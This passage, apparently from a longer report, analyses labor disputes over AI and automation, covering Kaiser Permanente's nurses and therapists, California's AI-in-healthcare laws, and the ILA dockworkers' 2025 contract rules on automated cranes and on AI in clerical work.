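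These studies are all about warnings, and staffing software lacks comparable evidence. There seems to be no published trial of how patients fare when a hospital uses Epic's acuity scores to set staffing. In a 2002 study in *JAMA*, Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of a surgical patient dying within 30 days, so the harm could be serious if acuity scores regularly come out too low. Kaiser could check for this by comparing its scores with the hours of care that patients turn out to need. The nurses' demand for proof before use seems more reasonable for this software than for the other tools in dispute.

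### Kaiser's therapists and call centers

The nurses' union picketed 22 Kaiser sites in September 2025 over layoffs and AI, according to *Kaiser Permanente nurses hit picket line to protest recent layoffs and AI* (Gomez, 2025). The first strike over AI at Kaiser came from a different union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which does not belong to NNU. On March 18, 2026, up to 2,400 NUHW therapists, psychologists and social workers stopped work for a day, as Newser's *Mental Health Staffs Walk Out Over AI Policies* (2026) reported. NUHW members feared that Kaiser would train AI on transcripts of therapy sessions and eventually use AI to replace them.

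The California Nurses Association announced a sympathy strike by more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses for the same day. Supporting the therapists let the nurses strike over AI more than five months before their own contract expired.

The therapists' talks then stalled over the same issue. In June, Kaiser executives Sims and Smith told staff that the union had rejected the company's AI proposal (*Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation*, 2026). Kaiser said the two sides had met 34 times by July 1 and were at a standstill. NUHW also alleges that an online tool screens mental health patients without a clinician reviewing their answers in real time, which the union says is illegal in California. CalMatters reported in *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) that Kaiser did not attend a public hearing on the claims for the second time in two years.

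About 1,000 of Kaiser's unionized nurses advise patients by phone from call centers. In The Markup's July investigation, *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs* (2026), seven current and former call-center nurses said that managers routinely criticized nurses for calls longer than 15 minutes and that call time counted toward a monthly score. Nurses once had around 10 minutes between calls to finish their notes, but now typically get 30 seconds or less when lines are busy. One nurse recalled that fear of a reprimand led her to spend less time comforting a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer.

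Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance or enforcing limits on call length. The Markup found no evidence that patients were harmed, and a 2024 records request turned up no complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because patients cannot know that a nurse felt rushed. The seven accounts agree, but some came from union representatives, and talks on a new contract were about to begin.

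The clearest example of AI described in the investigation is a tool that Kaiser tested from summer to November 2024, which rated the empathy and tone of nurses and patients from their voices. Nurses signed a petition against it, and one said it graded them wrongly "all the time". Kaiser ended the test, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. Timing calls doesn't require AI, so a contract that regulated only AI would leave most of the pressure on these nurses in place.

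### The contract expires

Kaiser and the nurses' union met five times in July 2026. *Negotiations underway on a new agreement* (Sims and Smith, 2026) listed the topics so far, which included travel nurses, disaster preparedness and staffing ratios but not AI. The Northern California contract expired on August 31, and the next day nurses picketed 22 sites without stopping work. They wanted better staffing and a role in decisions about how Kaiser tests and introduces AI, according to Local News Matters.

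KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026) reported Kaiser's response that it meets or exceeds state staffing rules and that its nurses are among the best paid in the country. Kaiser Permanente's *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026) put a typical staff nurse's pay in Northern California at over $100 an hour, about 7 percent above the market. High pay is a reasonable answer to a wage demand, but it doesn't address who controls the software. Neither side appears to have announced a new agreement by early December.

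### What California law leaves to bargaining

Three recent California laws regulate AI in healthcare:

- **AB 3030**, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information and how to reach a person instead. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.
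- **SB 1120**, in force since the same date, covers health insurers. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.
- **AB 489**, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed professional is giving the advice.

AB 489 addresses one of the nurses' grievances, the AI "nurses" that the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Hippocratic AI promoted in March 2024 as costing $9 an hour. The law restricts what a company may call such a product, but hospitals can still buy it. None of the three laws limits the use of acuity scores to set staffing, lets a nurse overrule a predicted discharge date, or restricts the monitoring of call-center staff.

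The union has tried to fill some of these gaps through the legislature. It backed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to promote, discipline or evaluate them. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, as he had vetoed the truck bills. Lawmakers brought back a version in 2026 as SB 947. Another bill that year would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation for overriding automated recommendations and require healthcare providers to give staff a yearly list of the automated systems they use. Kaiser declined to give The Markup such a list.

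### What nurses have won in contracts

Kaiser's contract with the California Nurses Association already required the company to notify the union of new technology. Notice gives a union time to object but does not oblige the employer to change its plans. The union says that Kaiser sometimes failed to give notice, and it has asked members to report any new tools. The union did stop a trial that would have used cameras in place of the nurses who sit with confused patients.

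Nurses at Keck Medicine, who belong to the same union, obtained a stronger commitment when the hospital switched to an acuity system called Clairvia. They demanded to bargain and were planning a picket when the hospital confirmed in writing that a registered nurse would make the final decision on how many hours of nursing patients needed. This allows nurses to correct an acuity score that is too low, but it still relies on individual nurses to contradict the software and on the hospital to find the extra staff.

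At the University of California, the union negotiated a role for nurses at an earlier stage, when technology is chosen and designed. Under a deal reached in November 2025, more than 25,000 nurses are to have "a central role" when the university chooses, designs and checks new tools, including AI, according to the California Nurses Association's *Tentative Agreement Reached*. The agreement would run until January 2030. These terms come closest to what the union demanded when it protested outside Kaiser, but the wording is from the union's own summary for members, and a central role would not amount to a veto.

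In New York City, nearly 15,000 nurses struck five hospitals in January 2026, Good Morning America (2026) reported. It was the largest nursing strike in the city's history. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, an NNU affiliate, listed safeguards on AI among its gains, along with pay and protection from workplace violence.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh belong to a different union, SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania. On October 26, 2026, they ratified a three-year contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). Eleven days earlier, 99 percent of those voting had authorized a strike. The contract also raises staffing levels across units, which may protect nurses more than the AI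 term does, because it is easier to count nurses on a ward than to prove that software influenced a manager's decision.

As the unions describe them, none of these terms bans an entire use of AI, as the dockworkers' contract does for clerical work. They mostly give nurses a say or the final decision about a patient's care, so their effect depends heavily on how arbitrators interpret phrases such as "clinical judgment". Arbitration can also be slow, and although an arbitrator can order back pay years later, no ruling can fix a past shift that was short a nurse. In October 2026, Kaiser's nurses won a ruling that could be worth tens of millions of dollars over a new payroll system's underpayments, which dated back to at least 2021, according to KQED's *Kaiser Permanente to Pay Owed Wages to More Than 1,000 Nurses* (2026).

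## The October 2024 port strike and the automation rules that followed

The ILA was strong enough to seek limits on automation directly from employers. It reached a new contract after a three-day strike and three more months of talks. The contract bans some kinds of automation until 2030 and lets employers introduce others once they have negotiated over staffing.

### From an automatic gate to a strike

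The previous contract, which ran from 2018 to 2024, already barred fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers could bring in semi-automated equipment only after the two sides agreed on staffing and worker protections. In June 2024 the ILA called off talks on a new contract, accusing the carrier Maersk and its affiliate APM Terminals of breaking these rules in Mobile, Alabama. They used an automatic gate there to process trucks without ILA labor.

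On October 1 the union began its first coastwide strike since 1977. News reports usually put the number of strikers at 45,000, more than twice Labor Notes' count of 20,000. FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract* reported that the new contract covered 24,000 container workers, so the larger figure may include members who mostly handle other cargo or work only occasionally. President Biden declined to seek a court order that could have sent the strikers back to work for 80 days.

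Just before the strike, employers had offered raises of nearly 50 percent over six years, while the union wanted 77 percent. They settled on 62 percent on October 3. The strike ended that day, and the two sides extended the old contract to January 15 and put off the question of automation (Fortune, 2024). The raise still depended on finishing the rest of the contract, so both sides had a lot to lose if the talks on automation failed. Top hourly pay rises from $39 to $63 over the six years and reached $54 in October 2026. New workers now start at $30 and need four qualifying years to reach the top rate.

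### The dispute over semi-automated cranes

The talks broke down in November over rail-mounted gantry cranes (RMGs), which move over the stacks of containers in a terminal's yard. In the semi-automated version, a computer moves and stacks the containers, and a person at a remote desk takes over to place one on a truck. The cranes need only very narrow gaps between containers, so a port can store more on the same land.

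The employers said they weren't trying to eliminate jobs, and that the union wanted to restrict technology some of the union's ports had used for nearly two decades. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, replied that the cranes were effectively automated. He said the operator controlled only the last six feet of a container's trip to the truck, and that employers would automate that part too.

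In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders at Mar-a-Lago and came out against port automation. He wrote that the money it saved was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. Chirls reports in *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* that Harold Daggett, the ILA's president and Dennis's father, later credited Trump with helping to bring about the deal. It's hard to know how much difference Trump made, because the employers also faced the threat of a second strike on January 15, five days before he took office.

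The two sides reached a deal on January 8, 2025. Schuler (2025) reported in *Done Deal* that nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved it in February and that the parties signed it on March 11.

Harold Daggett said the contract gave "full protections against automation", but the union had earlier said it would not accept even semi-automation. According to The Maritime Executive, the Associated Press and Bloomberg described a compromise in which employers could introduce technology that did not eliminate jobs. The contract's text is closer to their account than to Daggett's.

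### What the contract bans and what it allows

Most of the rules are in Article XI of the USMX agreement, which defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". The rules on clerical work are in Article VIII.

| Technology | Rule until September 30, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which load and unload ships | Banned |
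| Automation or AI that performs clerical functions | Banned |
| RMGs deployed after the contract was signed | Allowed, with minimum staffing |
| RMGs already in use | Allowed, with their existing staffing |
| Minor technology that does not change jobs or reduce hours | Allowed if both sides' committee leaders agree |
| Other new technology | Allowed after the procedure below |

The definition of full automation is narrow. A terminal where one person supervised dozens of machines would arguably not be "devoid of human interaction", so the ban alone would save few jobs. The staffing talks matter more, and they follow a fixed procedure:

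1. The employer notifies the local unions and the New Technology Committee, which has three members from each side. It describes the technology's likely effects, proposes staffing levels and certifies that it has not bought the equipment yet.
2. The employer and the local unions have 120 days to negotiate. They may try out the technology for about 30 of those days. The committee's two leaders then have up to 30 days to review any agreement.
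3. If the local talks fail, the committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. If the committee deadlocks, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
5. The arbitrator must issue an award within 30 days after the arbitration ends.

A contested proposal could take 180 days to reach an arbitrator, who could take another 30 days after the hearings to issue an award. The employer could order the equipment only after that, and large cranes can take about two years to arrive. Both sides must agree to extend these deadlines.

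The union can use this procedure to delay a permitted machine and influence how employers staff it, but not to veto it. Article XI forbids new technology until the parties agree on staffing and protections "or upon completion of" the procedure, so an employer who fails to persuade the union can still go ahead after winning in arbitration. The contract gives arbitrators little guidance, since it commits both sides to protecting the workforce and to improving safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity. An arbitrator could require so many workers that the employer dropped the purchase, but the union can't count on that.

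The union can also demand an audit of any technology that has been through the procedure. The two sides jointly choose an outside auditor. If the auditor finds a violation, the employer must pay $10,000 a day into the port's container royalty fund. An employer who refuses to acknowledge a violation also loses the protection of the no-strike clause, and the ILA may refuse to work for that employer.

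### Staffing five new cranes

Suppose a terminal adds five RMGs. When it is handling trucks at the gate and a ship at the same time, the contract requires at least one operator per machine, or five in total. When it is handling only a ship, the local parties negotiate the number, and both the ILA and USMX must approve it. The contract sets no minimum for hours when only the gate is open.

The operators may sit at remote desks, but they must control the containers' vertical and horizontal movement when the cranes serve ships and trucks. For work within the stacks, employers may give them technology such as anti-sway controls and position sensors. According to an appendix, people can do this work, and skilled operators have handled two-inch gaps with such aids.

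If one person could otherwise have supervised all five cranes, the rule adds four operators. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, their basic pay would be $1,728 for an eight-hour shift, or $432,000 for 250 shifts a year, before benefits and overtime. The Port of Virginia's *Virginia Moves Forward with Purchase of New ASCs for North Berth Modernization* (2023) announced the purchase of 36 cranes for nearly $150 million, so five might cost about $21 million. The extra pay each year would be about 2 percent of that price, or more at a terminal that ran gate and ship work together on several shifts a day. That would reduce the savings from the cranes, but a port that needed the space would probably still buy them.

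Labor Notes reported in January 2025, before the full text was public, that the added jobs would also cover cranes already in use. The final contract instead "red circles" those cranes, meaning that they keep their existing staffing. The exemption is large, because Virginia alone had 116 automated rail-mounted gantry cranes in early 2022, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of Virginia Orders Three More Rail-mounted Gantry Cranes* (2022).

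### The ban on AI in clerical work

ILA clerks and checkers record which containers enter and leave, plan where the containers go on the ship and in the yard, and keep time. Software could take over much of this work without new machinery. Article VIII, Section 3(g) forbids employers from using "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing for the performance of clerical functions".

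This is much stricter than the rules for cranes, because it bans a use of the technology however many workers the employer offers to keep. But the contract defines neither automation nor artificial intelligence. The next sentence of the section requires employers to bring any technology that affects clerks' jobs to the New Technology Committee, and it lists optical character recognition, which reads container numbers from camera images. An employer could argue that it may use such a system with the committee's approval. The union could answer that a system that reads and records the number does a clerk's job, which the first sentence forbids.

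Other parts of Article VIII deal with situations like the one in Mobile. At every gate transaction, a clerk must visually confirm the container's details in real time, not from a recording. Some senior clerks also get read-only access to the terminal's operating system, which shows who has entered or changed information. If they find signs that someone else, or a program, has done clerks' work, the local union can request an audit. These rules help the ILA detect violations. Nurses' unions mostly lack a similar way to do so, because hospital staff usually can't see how a score was produced or who changed it.

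The union may also be able to strike over this ban. The no-strike clause lists Section 3(g) among its exceptions, although the section contains nothing about stopping work. The right to withhold labor when an employer refuses to acknowledge a violation is in Section 3(e). The reference to 3(g) may be a drafting error, but the ILA could still rely on it.

### Whether the limits cost productivity

Critics of the ILA argue that its limits on automation keep American ports slow and expensive. The World Bank's index of how long ships spend in port has ranked most large US ports well below the leading Asian ones, many of which have automated heavily. But Los Angeles and Long Beach, which have the most automated terminals in the country, ranked at the bottom of the 2021 index. The pandemic had caused a huge backlog there, and most of their terminals were still conventional, so their ranking isn't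 good evidence against automation either.

Studies of automated terminals have found cost savings more often than productivity gains. McKinsey's 2018 report *The future of automated ports* found that automation cut operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but also reduced productivity by 7 to 15 percent. McKinsey advises port operators and had no obvious reason to understate the benefits. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

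The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in March 2024 that all ten of the largest US container ports used some automation. It relied heavily on interviews with port operators, unions and others, who described mixed effects on jobs, safety and performance. The report is a useful survey of what ports have installed, but interviews can't establish which effects were caused by automation.

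Two studies from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about jobs at two automated terminals, Long Beach Container Terminal and TraPac in Los Angeles. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, commissioned by the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargains for West Coast employers, found that paid union hours at the two terminals rose 31.5 percent between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9 percent at the ports' other terminals. In a study funded by the West Coast dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), the nonprofit Economic Roundtable estimated that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021.

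Both findings could be correct. If a terminal used 100 hours of labor to move 100 containers in 2015 and 131.5 hours to move 200 in 2021, its total hours would have risen 31.5 percent while its hours per container fell by about a third. Without automation, the 200 containers would have taken 200 hours.

The effect on jobs depends on where the extra cargo would otherwise have gone. Automation may have created work if it let the ports accept cargo that they would have lost to Canada or the East Coast. But if the cargo would have gone to a conventional terminal next door, dockworkers there lost hours that the employers' study doesn't count as a loss. The Long Beach terminal was also opening in stages during those years, which would have raised its hours even without automation.

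The unions also argue that any savings go mainly to shipping lines, most of them foreign, while dockworkers spend their wages near the port. Ports with little room to expand can fairly reply that denser stacks let them handle more cargo without new land. But the ILA contract already lets employers use RMGs to "densify and grow", provided the machines have operators. On the evidence so far, ports probably lose more in labor savings than in speed because of the bans. Most of these studies describe systems designed before 2020, though, and the losses could grow as the technology improves before 2030.

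### The West Coast contract

Under contract terms that date from 2008, the ILWU allows employers to introduce robotic terminals and concedes that new technology "necessarily displaces traditional longshore work and workers". In return, the union's members maintain and repair the new equipment. The union took the same approach in its 1960 agreement.

The ILWU's current contract covers about 22,000 workers at 29 ports and runs through 2028 (Schuler, 2026, *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals*). It gives the union a claim to mechanics' jobs that will last as long as the machines do, but a terminal needs fewer mechanics than drivers. The ILA's contract protects more of the existing jobs, but the union will have to win those protections again in 2030.

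### New cranes in Virginia

In May 2023, the Port of Virginia ordered 36 cranes for the north berth of Norfolk International Terminals. They replace straddle carriers, which are tall, driver-operated vehicles that carry containers between their legs. The port expected 18 cranes in mid-2025 and the other 18 by mid-2027.

In August 2025 the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, the state agency that owns the port. The union alleged that the port had installed the cranes without the advance notice and joint review the new contract requires, according to The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency at Virginia*. Virginia law prohibits state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the authority set up a company, Virginia International Terminals, to employ the dockworkers and sign contracts. The authority argued that the contract did not bind it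 because the company was the employer.

A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and left the union free to file again (Chirls, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). The ruling leaves open a possible gap in Article XI, which requires employers to complete the procedure before buying equipment. In Virginia, however, the state owns the port and can buy the cranes. The port also ordered the cranes almost two years before the parties signed the contract.

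The union could instead pursue the operating company, a USMX member, through the grievance procedure. If an auditor found a violation, the fine of $10,000 a day would come to $3.65 million a year, or about 2.4 percent of the cranes' cost. A port that wanted the cranes badly enough could afford that. The ILA's right to withhold labor from an employer who won't acknowledge a violation is a much bigger threat.

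The staffing rule seems to cover these cranes, because the port expected the first of them after the signing. If so, all 36 would need operators whenever gate and ship work ran at the same time. Six more RMGs reached Norfolk in November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026).

Automation has not caused an obvious collapse in employment at the port. Union records showed an increase in longshore hiring, according to Virginia Business' *Port of Virginia expands capacity with $1.4B gateway program* (2026), which cited the New York Times. As in Los Angeles, the hiring figures don't show how many people the port would have hired with conventional equipment. The port handled 3.23 million twenty-foot container units in 2025 and expects to have capacity for 5.8 million in 2027, when it finishes a fifth berth for the largest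 ships. Employment will probably depend as much on whether enough cargo arrives to fill that capacity as on the staffing rule.

News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to mention any arbitration award under Article XI. The contract doesn't require the parties to publish awards, so arbitrators may have decided cases without public notice.

### The campaign abroad

The ILA has also taken its campaign overseas because the carriers it bargains with, and their affiliates, run terminals around the world. In 2025 it met with dockworkers' unions from other countries in Lisbon to discuss resisting automation. The ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) described the Global Maritime Agreement signed there as a landmark. Harold Daggett has called for dockworkers in different countries to act together against companies that automate.

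American law and the union's own contract limit what the ILA can do for its allies. The contract's no-strike clause has no exception for a foreign terminal's purchase of robots. If the ILA refused to handle a carrier's ships in New York because of automation in Europe, employers could sue for breach of contract and might also argue that the refusal was an illegal secondary boycott. For the next few years, the pressure would have to come mainly from dockworkers in other countries.
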